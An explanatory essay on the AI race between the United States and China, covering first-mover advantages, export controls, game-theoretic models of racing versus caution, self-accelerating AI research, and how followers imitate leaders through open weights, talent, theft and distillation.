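# AI Races Between Leading States: First-Mover Advantage, Copying and the Restriction of Technology

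## Leaders, followers and the technology they compete over

In an AI race between states, governments and the companies on their territory try to develop and use artificial intelligence faster than their rivals, because they expect economic, military or political gains from being ahead. The two main contestants are the United States, which has the most capable systems, and China, which is some months behind. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls this order bipolar. In 2024 the United States had forty notable AI models, China fifteen and Europe three.

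Unlike a race for territory or oil, the AI race is in large part a competition for information, which a capable rival can often reproduce for less than it cost to create. A *first-mover advantage* is a benefit that goes to whoever has a capability first and is not fully available to later arrivals. A *fast follower* is a state or firm that lets another make the breakthrough and reproduces it soon after, at lower cost. Fast followers threaten first-mover advantages, and a good part of American and Chinese AI policy is an attempt to protect or erode those advantages.

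### What an AI capability consists of

The AI systems that states compete over are mostly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and code and can then write, reason, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. To build one and profit from it, a country needs six things, some of which are much easier for a rival to obtain than others.

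Chips and data centres are physical and scarce. They supply the computing power, or *compute*, used to train a model and then run it for users. According to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which the Dutch firm ASML makes. They make advanced chips with older equipment instead, with lower yields and a higher cost per chip, as Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this helps less than people suppose, since spare power does not make up for missing chips.

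Training methods are information, so once a laboratory publishes one, others need little more than the paper and enough compute to try it. The Chinese firm DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the computing and memory needed for one central operation in language models, and Chan notes that other Chinese laboratories, including Z.ai, adopted it.

Data is also information, but some of it is much easier to get than the rest. In the first stage of training, a model learns from general text, and Qian finds that for this text American and Chinese laboratories draw largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. The later stages need specialised material, such as exercises and simulated tasks, which a firm has to make or buy.

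A model's *weights* are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Training may be very expensive, but the weights are stored in a file, which makes them the easiest component to copy. If the developer publishes that file for anyone to download, the model is called an *open-weight model*. Firms that keep their weights secret sell access to the model's answers instead, but a rival can still train its own model on those answers, which is called *distillation*.

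Skilled researchers are scarce, and each can work in only one place at a time, but they take the methods they know to their next employer. According to Segal, China trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. Few of those who settle in the United States seem to leave. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to research cited by Qian.

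A competitor can imitate the features of a deployed application, but not its customers, its revenue or the years a hospital or army has spent learning to work with it. *Adoption*, the use of a technology across an economy or armed force as distinct from the ability to build it, is slow for both leaders and followers.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology, or of the knowledge needed to make it, from the leader to others. In AI, it happens mostly through methods, model weights and people. Published methods are harder to restrict than chips, because a government can stop a shipment at a port but cannot recall a paper.

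### The present order

American models lead the newest rankings. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, from the American firm Anthropic, scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The previous best, GPT-6 Astra from the American firm OpenAI, scored five points lower (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic and OpenAI also held the top five places on a different index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt in October. Their best score there was 58, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, scored 46. With Fable 5.2 included, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives 65 for the leader and 47 for Kimi, the best Chinese model. Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, with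 Chinese models seven months behind on average.

Some measures show the United States and China almost level. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed by 3 per cent. The estimate rests on a single benchmark, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. On Artificial Analysis's rebuilt index, a version of the same DeepSeek model scored 32 against the leader's 58. The second comparison deserves more weight, since most of that index rests on private questions or hidden answers, which developers cannot train on, and its tasks leave more room for strong models' scores to differ. Ordinary users may notice less of a difference. In the November ranking that ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces, which is based on people's votes between anonymous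 answers, American models fill the top ten and the first Chinese model comes twentieth, 39 points behind the leader. Such a gap is usually read to mean that people would prefer the top model's answer to the Chinese model's about 56 times in a hundred.

Most Chinese AI firms also publish the weights of their strongest models, as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* points out, whereas the leading American firms mostly sell access. Moonshot at first held back the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro but has since released them, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. But Alibaba, whose Qwen models have been among the most popular open ones, kept its large Qwen 4 closed.

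The United States and China are much further apart in compute than in models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one; 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at sixteen to one. Counting by location leaves out the chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates at about a fifth of their supply. Even at seven to one, it is surprising that Chinese models are only months behind.

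The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea play smaller roles. Segal describes them as hoping to become strong in some part of the supply chain, or to gain as much from adopting AI well as others gain from inventing it.

### From first place to restriction, and what follows

These facts are linked by cause and effect, though almost every link is disputed. Being first is valuable, so states and firms spend heavily to get there. Copying then erodes that value. The leader responds by restricting what others can get, for instance through *export controls*, rules that forbid the transfer of goods, software or services abroad or require a license for it. The follower looks for ways around the restrictions and builds its own substitutes. All of this affects *safety precautions*, the effort spent on making a system less likely to cause serious harm, because precautions usually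 slow development. It also affects whether the rivals can agree on anything.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, technologies with many uses, and argued that its military value to a pioneer depends on where the advances come from. If armies can adapt what commercial firms build, the technology will spread quickly and the pioneer will keep little of its advantage. The pioneer will keep more if the decisive uses come from secret military research, or if compute becomes too expensive for all but the richest. He also recalled that the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and first imagined it as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleships, but the American and Japanese navies turned it into a floating airfield and changed naval warfare. Chan sees a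 similar preference for use over invention in Beijing, where policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI than about putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. AI that speeds up AI research could upset this reasoning, because Segal warns that it could widen the gap between leaders and followers until the followers can never close it.

People also disagree about how much of China's progress is copying. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are close to American ones because of loopholes in American export controls and large-scale distillation of American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, since it sells the models that others distil. Chan accepts that the distillation is serious but thinks it can improve a model only so far, and points to published Chinese research that American specialists recognise as original.

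Opinion on restriction is similarly divided. Anthropic believes that closing loopholes in the export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chan thinks the controls have slowed China in the near term but have also driven it to build its own chip industry, which may leave it less dependent in the long run. Both could be right, in which case much depends on whether the most important advances in AI come before or after China has good chips in quantity, which nobody knows. The US government is still tightening the controls. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule that requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese firms.

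Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down to take precautions only by as much as their lead over China allows, so a larger lead would give them more time to be careful. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer. If no lead is ever considered large enough, a larger one will not make democracies more cautious. Rivals can still cooperate in some areas. Chan, who supports export controls, also wants the two governments to develop common safety protocols, partly because a criminal can combine American and Chinese models to get around the safeguards of each.

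### Payoffs, equilibria and the prisoner's dilemma

Writers on AI races often use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A *payoff* is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for one player. Suppose two equally matched states each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to take care, by spending time on safety precautions, or to hurry. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

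| | State B takes care | State B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **State A takes care** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **State A hurries** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B takes care, A gets 3 by taking care and 4 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 0 by taking care and 1 by hurrying. A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, the same holds for B. Both hurry and each gets 1. This is an *equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. Yet both states would prefer to take care and get 3 each. A game is a *prisoner's dilemma* when each player has a best choice whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither made that choice. The name comes from a story about two prisoners who each gain by confessing, whatever the other does, but would both be better off if neither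 confessed.

Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma assumes that a state gains more by hurrying alone than it would if both took care. Suppose instead that copying is so easy that a state that hurries alone soon loses most of its advantage, and its payoff falls from 4 to 2. If B takes care, A now gets 3 by taking care and only 2 by hurrying, so mutual care is an equilibrium. Mutual haste is still an equilibrium too, because a state that takes care while its rival hurries gets 0 instead of 1. Each state's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do, so trust and verification can change the result.

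### Firms that build and states that set the rules

The table simplifies a great deal by treating each state as a single player. Public money drove much of the work on nuclear physics, space flight and the early internet, but the money in AI is mostly private. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of American federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. MeriTalk, reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, gives $285.9 billion of private investment for 2025. Firms can raise such sums because they expect paying customers, and they have used the money to gather the chips, the researchers and most of the knowledge of what the models can do. Governments have other means of influence, such as licensing exports, approving power lines and data centres, subsidising chip factories, buying for their armed forces and writing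 the law.

A government does not automatically control what its firms have built. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal considers the relationship between government and firms more stable in China, where the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private effort towards it. But firms build the technology there too, and their aims differ somewhat from the state's. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about human-level AI, while the planners want adoption. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American firms at the frontier against dozens of Chinese firms that take turns leading, so China's position does not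 depend on any one company.

Firms within a country also race each other. Anthropic's best model led Artificial Analysis's October index, with OpenAI's one point behind and the best Chinese model twelve points behind. An American company that paused for a few weeks would lose its place to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up, so some of the pressure to hurry would remain even if China left the race.

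The benefits also cross borders. Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service. The American firm Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but has since lost much of it because of American export controls. An "American lead" in AI is shorthand for the gap between the best American and Chinese firms. How much wealth, security or influence the American state can gain from that lead depends on its dealings with companies it does not own.

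## What a state gains by being first

Being first in AI could bring a state a military edge, higher income, leverage over countries that depend on it, and faster research into still better AI. Leaders in steel, railways and computing also gained income and military strength. Faster research differs from the other gains because it could make a small lead grow by itself, and most claims that an AI lead could become permanent depend on this effect.

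### A military or cyber edge

An armed force with better AI can search drone footage and plan operations faster, and coordinate more machines at once. A state whose model is the first to find a flaw in widely used software can repair its own systems and break into a rival's. That advantage ends when the rival repairs the flaw, and it shrinks once the rival has a model that can also find such flaws.

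A military lead should last longer if it comes from secret research than from commercial products. Horowitz gives examples of both in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*. The Pentagon's Project Maven analyses drone video with image recognition that firms first developed for other purposes, so other countries with a good technology industry can soon do the same. Software that helps a commander run an entire battle has no obvious commercial equivalent, so an army would have to develop it in secret, and rivals would find it harder to imitate. Such a lead can last for decades. Arbel and Tokson (2026) accept in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that this has happened with stealth aircraft, but they attribute it to factories, capital and manufacturing know-how, which matter less for software.

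Nuclear weapons limit what a lead in AI can achieve. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would have to destroy nearly all the rival's weapons in a single attempt, without ever having rehearsed it under real conditions. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, set up decoys, or choose between plans by tossing a coin, which the attacker's AI could not predict. If missile defences became very good, the defender could smuggle small weapons into the attacker's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. This is a strong argument that invading China, Russia or the United States would remain unsafe, but it applies less to countries that have neither nuclear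 weapons nor a nuclear ally.

### Income from an early start

In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery gave three reasons why the first firm in a market may stay ahead. It learns from experience and research, so its costs fall before its competitors' do. It can take scarce inputs, such as the best sites or suppliers. Its customers may stay because switching suppliers takes time and money. But later firms can use the pioneer's research without paying for it, wait to see what customers want, and move faster when the technology changes.

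AI firms can gain in all these ways, though some of the gains look fragile. A firm that orders most of a year's supply of advanced chips leaves fewer for its competitors until new factories open. A leader can also spread its training costs over more customers. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. A leader with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a follower with 20 million has to recover $50. But if the follower can reproduce the model for $100 million, it has to recover only $5 from each customer, and the leader loses its cost advantage.

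Standards can keep customers from switching for much longer. When a product becomes more useful as more people use it, which economists call a *network effect*, a small early lead can become a near-monopoly. Arbel and Tokson see few such effects in AI. People can switch models when another is cheaper or more convenient, and the leading firms change places in the rankings almost monthly. Arbel and Tokson admit it is hard to know whether this will last. A company that has built its software and trained its staff around one firm's AI agents may find it much harder to switch than someone who types questions into a chatbot.

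Lieberman and Montgomery were also writing about firms, and a state receives only part of what its firms earn, mainly through taxes and wages. Much of the benefit of AI goes to users, wherever they live. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of how much money people would want in exchange for giving up AI chatbots. It put the benefit to users well above the firms' revenue.

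### Leverage over dependent countries

A country that runs its offices and hospitals on foreign AI risks being cut off by its supplier. Few suppliers are available because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. According to Segal, firms themselves could withdraw data, compute or models from a weaker state in a dispute over taxes or content rules. They could also set technical and safety standards that leave governments little room to choose their own.

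This leverage lasts as long as the dependent country has no acceptable substitute. Publishing a model's weights weakens it, because nobody can take them back once a government has downloaded them, although the government still needs chips to run the model. Using the leverage also tends to weaken it. Fear of dependence is a large part of why the European Union, India and others want control over their own AI. Segal warns that partners may mistrust American technology if the US government politicises its relations with the firms.

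### When AI speeds up AI research

If a better model speeds up the research that leads to the next one, a leader could pull away from a follower that works just as hard. People usually call this feedback *recursive self-improvement*, but they use the term for several different things. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, progress that would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing.

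AI development can form a loop in which a more capable model adds to research effort, the research improves training methods, and better methods produce a more capable model. Training methods are more efficient when a laboratory needs less compute to reach a given level of capability. Estimates from past data suggest that a rise in research effort increases this efficiency by about the same percentage, and that a 15 per cent gain in efficiency adds about one point to the Epoch Capabilities Index. So if one extra point on the index makes research 15 per cent more productive, each point leads to another and the acceleration sustains itself. If research productivity rises by less than that, each point leads to less than one more and the acceleration fades.

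The best available estimate is that each additional point in a model's score raises engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have more recently reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, each point leads to only about 0.6 of another. For each point to lead to one more, productivity would have to rise by about 15 per cent per point, or more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

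Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and its errors could go either way. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers do not speed up research by the same amount, because research also needs compute. But the recent value could be much higher than the two-year average. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The feedback was probably not self-sustaining over the period as a whole, but it is getting stronger.

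Accelerating progress would make a lead more valuable without making it longer. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. The leader's capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, then in 1.5. The follower takes the same path six months later.

| Months since the start | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 times |
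| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 21 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 times |

The follower is never more than six months behind, yet the leader goes from 1.5 to 5 times as capable as the follower. If capability had doubled every 12 months, the leader would have stayed about 1.4 times as capable throughout. Arbel and Tokson argue that self-improvement gives a durable lead only if growth is exponential. Doubling at a steady pace is exponential growth, but the ratio between the two states' capabilities increases only if each doubling takes less time than the last.

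They cannot do so forever. Research may run short of compute, data, or people with the judgement to choose good problems, or it may reach steps that AI does not help with. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and even if the process used no compute at all, the total would fall only to 50. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. If the leader in the table got stuck at 16, the follower would reach 16 six months later, so the leader's large advantage would last only a few months.

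Compounding may occur across the whole field, not only within the leading state. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations that pass improvements to one another, and finds that the field as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. If most of the feedback comes through shared methods, a state that cut itself off to protect its lead would also lose some of the acceleration it expected.

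### When a lead would be decisive

A lead is decisive if it lets a state gain dominance that its rival cannot later undo. Claims that a lead would be decisive usually concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which can do most or all of the mental work that matters to an economy or an army at least as well as people can. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz describes how AGI could be an "end point" to the competition. In that case, the first country to have it would lock in its economic or military leadership, and others would either be unable to adopt it or gain little by doing so.

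Several things would have to be true at once. The feedback from AI to AI research would have to become self-sustaining and last long enough to open a large gap. The rival would have to be unable to steal or copy the results in the meantime. The gains would also have to extend to the abilities that produce wealth and military power. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term. A state might then have AI that is extraordinarily good at mathematics but much the same army as before. Finally, before the rival caught up, the leader would have to build the factories, weapons or institutions that turn ability into power.

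Horowitz doubted in 2018 that AGI would arrive so suddenly, or that one country would get far enough ahead to consolidate its position before others caught up. In his later essay he still treats AGI as the exception to his general view, because a system that could write other algorithms and work in many fields would give its owner a substantial advantage. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons also counts against a decisive lead, even if the gap becomes very large. Such a lead over a nuclear power therefore seems unlikely, though AI's growing role in research makes it harder to dismiss than in 2018.

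### Why use may matter more than invention

Horowitz expects commerce to spread AI quickly because private firms sell their products abroad, and competitors everywhere want to profit by imitating them. Knowing that something is possible also helps a competitor, even one that does not know how the first firm did it. Commerce spread railways too. They let nineteenth-century armies move troops much faster, but merchants wanted them for shipping goods, so every European power soon had a dense network.

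Countries then differ mainly in how well they use the technology. In the middle of the nineteenth century all the European armies could obtain railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them. In 1940 France and Britain had tanks, radios and aircraft, as Germany did, but lost because Germany had a better plan for using them together. Horowitz's theory of *adoption capacity* uses the cost of a military innovation, and how much an organisation must change to use it, to predict how the innovation will spread. High costs favour rich countries. The need for deep organisational change often hurts the leading power, whose officers have built their careers on the old methods.

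The small gap between American and Chinese models fits Horowitz's view. In his later essay, he also expected the relative cost of computing to fall, which would make imitation even easier. But the large American lead in compute suggests a bigger advantage for the leader.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar case about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses in almost every industry, more widely than its rivals do, and not by dominating the most important new industries, as many historians assume. German chemists led the world in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the strongest economy because it spread machine-based manufacturing across many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to run it. A century later Japan led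 in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, where businesses put computers to wider use.

On Ding's theory, a country that gets a new AI system a year late but teaches half its firms to use it will gain more than the inventor. Recent evidence suggests that adoption is still at an early stage everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. Most of the economic gains are therefore still available to both leaders and followers. Ding's theory is weakest if an early lead compounds. The technologies in his examples took decades to spread because training people was slow. If AI systems could do much of that work themselves, the best models might also spread fastest.

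### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of winning an AI race. The space race ended when Americans walked on the Moon, but nothing comparable would end a competition in AI. A state could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They consider this a moral abomination and a likely path to nuclear war, and think politicians who talk of victory should say whether they mean it.

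Defenders of racing can reply that a lead may be worth having even if it is temporary. Arbel and Tokson agree, but they say this is true of any competitive industry, and governments still regulate cars and medicines. A better reply is that a temporary lead can have permanent results. If a war over Taiwan broke out during a six-month advantage, the outcome could last for generations. Reaching self-sustaining acceleration first would also come close to winning the race for good. The objection that leads are temporary is stronger against the claim that every gain in AI is worth almost any risk than against the claim that some gains might be.

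### RAND's model of the choice to accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, uses a simple model to examine how large the prize must be before a state will take risks to win it. Two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risks. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive a payoff *A*. The other receives a smaller payoff *B* from adopting its rival's invention.

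If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which represents accidents, misuse or war. In this example, the invented values are 100 for *A*, 40 for *B*, 0.3 for *x* and 10 for *c*.

| | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
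|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps to baseline** | 70 each | Country 1 gets 48, Country 2 gets 72 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | Country 1 gets 72, Country 2 gets 48 | 60 each |

A country that accelerates alone has a 70 per cent chance of 100 and a 30 per cent chance of 40, minus the cost of 10, which comes to 72. That is better than the 70 it would get if both kept to the baseline. If the other country accelerates, joining in gives 60 and holding back gives 48. Both therefore accelerate and get 60 each, though both would have preferred 70. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

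(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is the increase in its chance of being first times how much more first place is worth than second. Here the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12, which is more than the cost of 10.

Now suppose that copying is easier and second place is worth 60. Accelerating alone gains a country only 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than the 10 it loses from the added danger. Two cautious countries get 80 each, and a country that accelerates alone gets 78, so caution is stable. Haste is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 70 by joining in and 62 by holding back. In this model, once one country has accelerated, a second adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two hasty countries might be more dangerous than one. If the second added enough danger, each country would want to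 hold back whenever the other accelerated.

With these numbers, the dilemma appears when the gap between first and second place exceeds 50. Even a small chance of a much larger gap can lead a government to accelerate. Suppose it thinks the gap is almost certainly 40, but sees some chance that AGI would be decisive and the gap 1,000. If that chance is slightly more than 1 per cent, the average gap exceeds 50 and accelerating becomes the better choice. The same reasoning should apply to disasters, where it favours caution. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of the prize by only a fifth, but exposes it to all of the added risk. A government would not want to accelerate first if it took a 1 per cent chance of an equally large disaster as seriously as a 1 per cent chance of the prize.

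Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries earn ordinary returns from AI while they wait. The further off AGI seems, the more those returns matter. With the same gap of 1,000 and an even chance of AGI arriving in each round, caution is stable only if its ordinary returns beat those of accelerating alone by 190 per round. If the chance is 1 per cent, the required margin falls to about 2. If the race has no finish line, the large prize for winning no longer affects the calculation.

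The model assumes that governments control the pace of their firms, that both governments see the same prize and the same risks, and that accelerating improves a country's chance of being first. It also assumes that first place is worth more than second. If a country did better by coming second and letting the leader pay for the research, neither would have a reason to hurry.

### Why belief is enough

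Governments may well disagree about the prize, and a race can start even if only one of them thinks it is large. Take the earlier case, where second place is worth 60 and caution is stable. Suppose Country 2 believes these numbers, but Country 1 believes first place is worth 260, which is 200 more than second place. Country 1 then accelerates whatever its rival does. Country 2 still thinks the prize is small, but it now gets 62 by holding back and 70 by accelerating, so it accelerates too.

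With these payoffs, accelerating is the better choice for Country 2 if it sees more than a one-in-five chance that Country 1 will accelerate, even if it is unsure what Country 1 believes. Such suspicions are hard to disprove because progress in AI is much harder to observe than the building of an aircraft carrier. Horowitz expected that states would therefore assume the worst of each other. He also thought they would feel pressure to race whether AI spread slowly or quickly. If it spread slowly, a rival's lead might be hard to copy, and if it spread quickly, they would need to race just to keep up.

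Each side's spending then seems to confirm the other's fears. Arbel and Tokson call the AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a state might also attack a rival's AI programme because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Evidence that the prize is small would calm a race only if both governments accepted it and each knew that the other did.

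## How a follower copies a leading AI system

A follower knows from the start that the goal can be reached, which no pioneer can know. It may also know which approach worked, and it can often use the finished product. AI developers learn from each other's published research, open-weight models, people they hire, stolen secrets and the answers of leading models. Depending on the channel, the follower may get anything from an idea to a complete working system.

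### Why imitation can cost less than invention

A pioneer pays for its failures as well as its successes. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to build a new kind of AI system, each costs $10 million to try, and at most one works. The pioneer thinks there is an even chance that none does. If one works, the pioneer needs 5.5 attempts on average to find it, which cost $55 million. If none works, it spends $100 million. On average it spends $77.5 million for a 50 per cent chance of success, or $155 million per success. The table compares this with the cost to a follower, using numbers that are also invented.

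| What the follower knows | Average cost per success |
|---|---|
| No more than the pioneer did | $155 million |
| One of the ten approaches works | $55 million |
| One of the ten works, and five particular ones do not | $30 million |
| Which approach works | $10 million |

Most of the follower's saving in this example comes from knowing that success is possible, which the leader reveals as soon as it shows its product to anyone. By keeping its methods secret, the leader can prevent only the rest of the saving.

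Research is only part of the cost of a new product, however. The economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner made the first systematic measurements of imitation in 1981, which Mansfield later summarised in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They collected data from American firms on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Competitors had already imitated 34 of these, and for the other 14 the researchers used detailed estimates from the original innovator. On average, legal imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 per cent as long. The costs included factories, equipment and the start of manufacturing and marketing, which an imitator cannot avoid by reading about the original research.

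For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent of what the original cost to develop. For about one in seven of all the products, it cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products. Patents do not reveal such know-how, and outsiders cannot easily get it.

Patents often failed to stop imitators. Competitors imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 per cent, and by about 30 per cent for drugs. Without a patent, a competitor could often work out a new drug's composition and start producing it quickly and cheaply.

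Data on factory goods from before 1981 cannot establish the ratio of copying cost to development cost for AI, but whether a follower can undercut the leader depends on that ratio. In the previous section's example, the follower did so by reproducing a $1 billion model for a tenth of the cost. At Mansfield's average ratio, it would spend $650 million and have to recover $32.50 from each customer, against the leader's $10, so the leader would keep its cost advantage.

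### Published research and open weights

A published paper gives a follower an idea and some evidence that it works. The follower still needs data, compute and engineers who can make the idea work at a large scale. Papers also tend to leave out much of what went wrong. Even so, Schneider and Mittelsteadt wrote in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* (2023) that researchers could get close to the frontier of knowledge just by reading freely available publications. This is true only of what laboratories choose to publish, and a firm that expects to profit from a method has a reason to keep it secret.

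A follower that downloads a model's open weights gets all of the model's capabilities and can train it further for new purposes. But the weights do not include the training data or the know-how used to produce them. A follower that relies on downloads has to wait for somebody else to publish the next model.

Chinese firms now publish many of their best models, while the leading American firms mostly do not, so open weights probably help American developers at least as much as Chinese ones. Open weights also help Chinese firms learn from each other. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article by a supporter of sanctions on Chinese laboratories, describes a "distillation cascade" in which a few laboratories extract abilities from American models and others then pick them up through published methods and open weights. If this description is right, shutting a few Chinese firms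 out of American models would not shut out the other firms that learn from them.

### Hired staff, stolen secrets and stolen weights

Researchers who change employers can bring the kind of know-how that Mansfield found hard to get from outside. In the example above, someone who remembers only which five approaches failed would save a new employer $25 million. But researchers cannot bring the old employer's data centre or the colleagues who understood the other parts of the system. People also move in both directions. Schneider and Mittelsteadt mention that Anthropic's Dario Amodei began his AI career at a Chinese firm's laboratory in California. Few of the leading Chinese researchers in the United States have left, which limits copying by this route, but a handful of well-placed people could still pass on an important method.

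Stolen documents or code can reveal a method that no laboratory has published. The thief still needs people who understand it and enough compute to put it to use.

Stolen weights are more valuable, since the thief gets the complete model. But the thief may not know how to build the next model, and will fall behind again unless it learns how or steals that one too. Schneider and Mittelsteadt quote Amodei as saying that a state whose top priority was to steal his firm's weights would succeed. He said this in 2023 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of how well laboratories protect their weights today.

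### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the *student*, on the answers of another, the *teacher*.

The developer begins with tasks that require the skill it wants, such as mathematics problems or requests for computer programs. The teacher model completes them, preferably showing its working. The developer then checks the answers, for instance by comparing the mathematics with known solutions or running the programs, and discards the bad ones.

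The student learns from the answers that remain. It reads a task and predicts the teacher's answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*, which is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1 and about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. The training program changes the student's weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for every token in every answer. The student gradually becomes more likely to answer as the teacher would, including on similar tasks that were not in the training set. The developer then tests the student and collects more answers for the tasks it still does poorly.

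Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described such a project in November 2024. According to Reuters, they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with the smaller GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 bilingual training examples. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Distillation with so few examples could be useful because Alibaba had already trained Qwen to read, write and calculate, using far more compute.

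Distillation saves the most effort on hard problems. A laboratory without a teacher model can let its own model try each problem many times and keep the successful attempts. If its model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the laboratory has to generate about 100 answers to get one it can use. A teacher that succeeds half the time needs about two. The laboratory can then reuse each good answer, and a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this is what makes distillation attractive to developers short of compute.

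The teacher's reasoning steps are often more valuable than its final answers. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, but the steps show how to reach it, and the student can apply them to other problems. Sunny Cheung, a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, told Reuters that Chinese military scientists try to capture this reasoning because it is much harder to teach than right answers.

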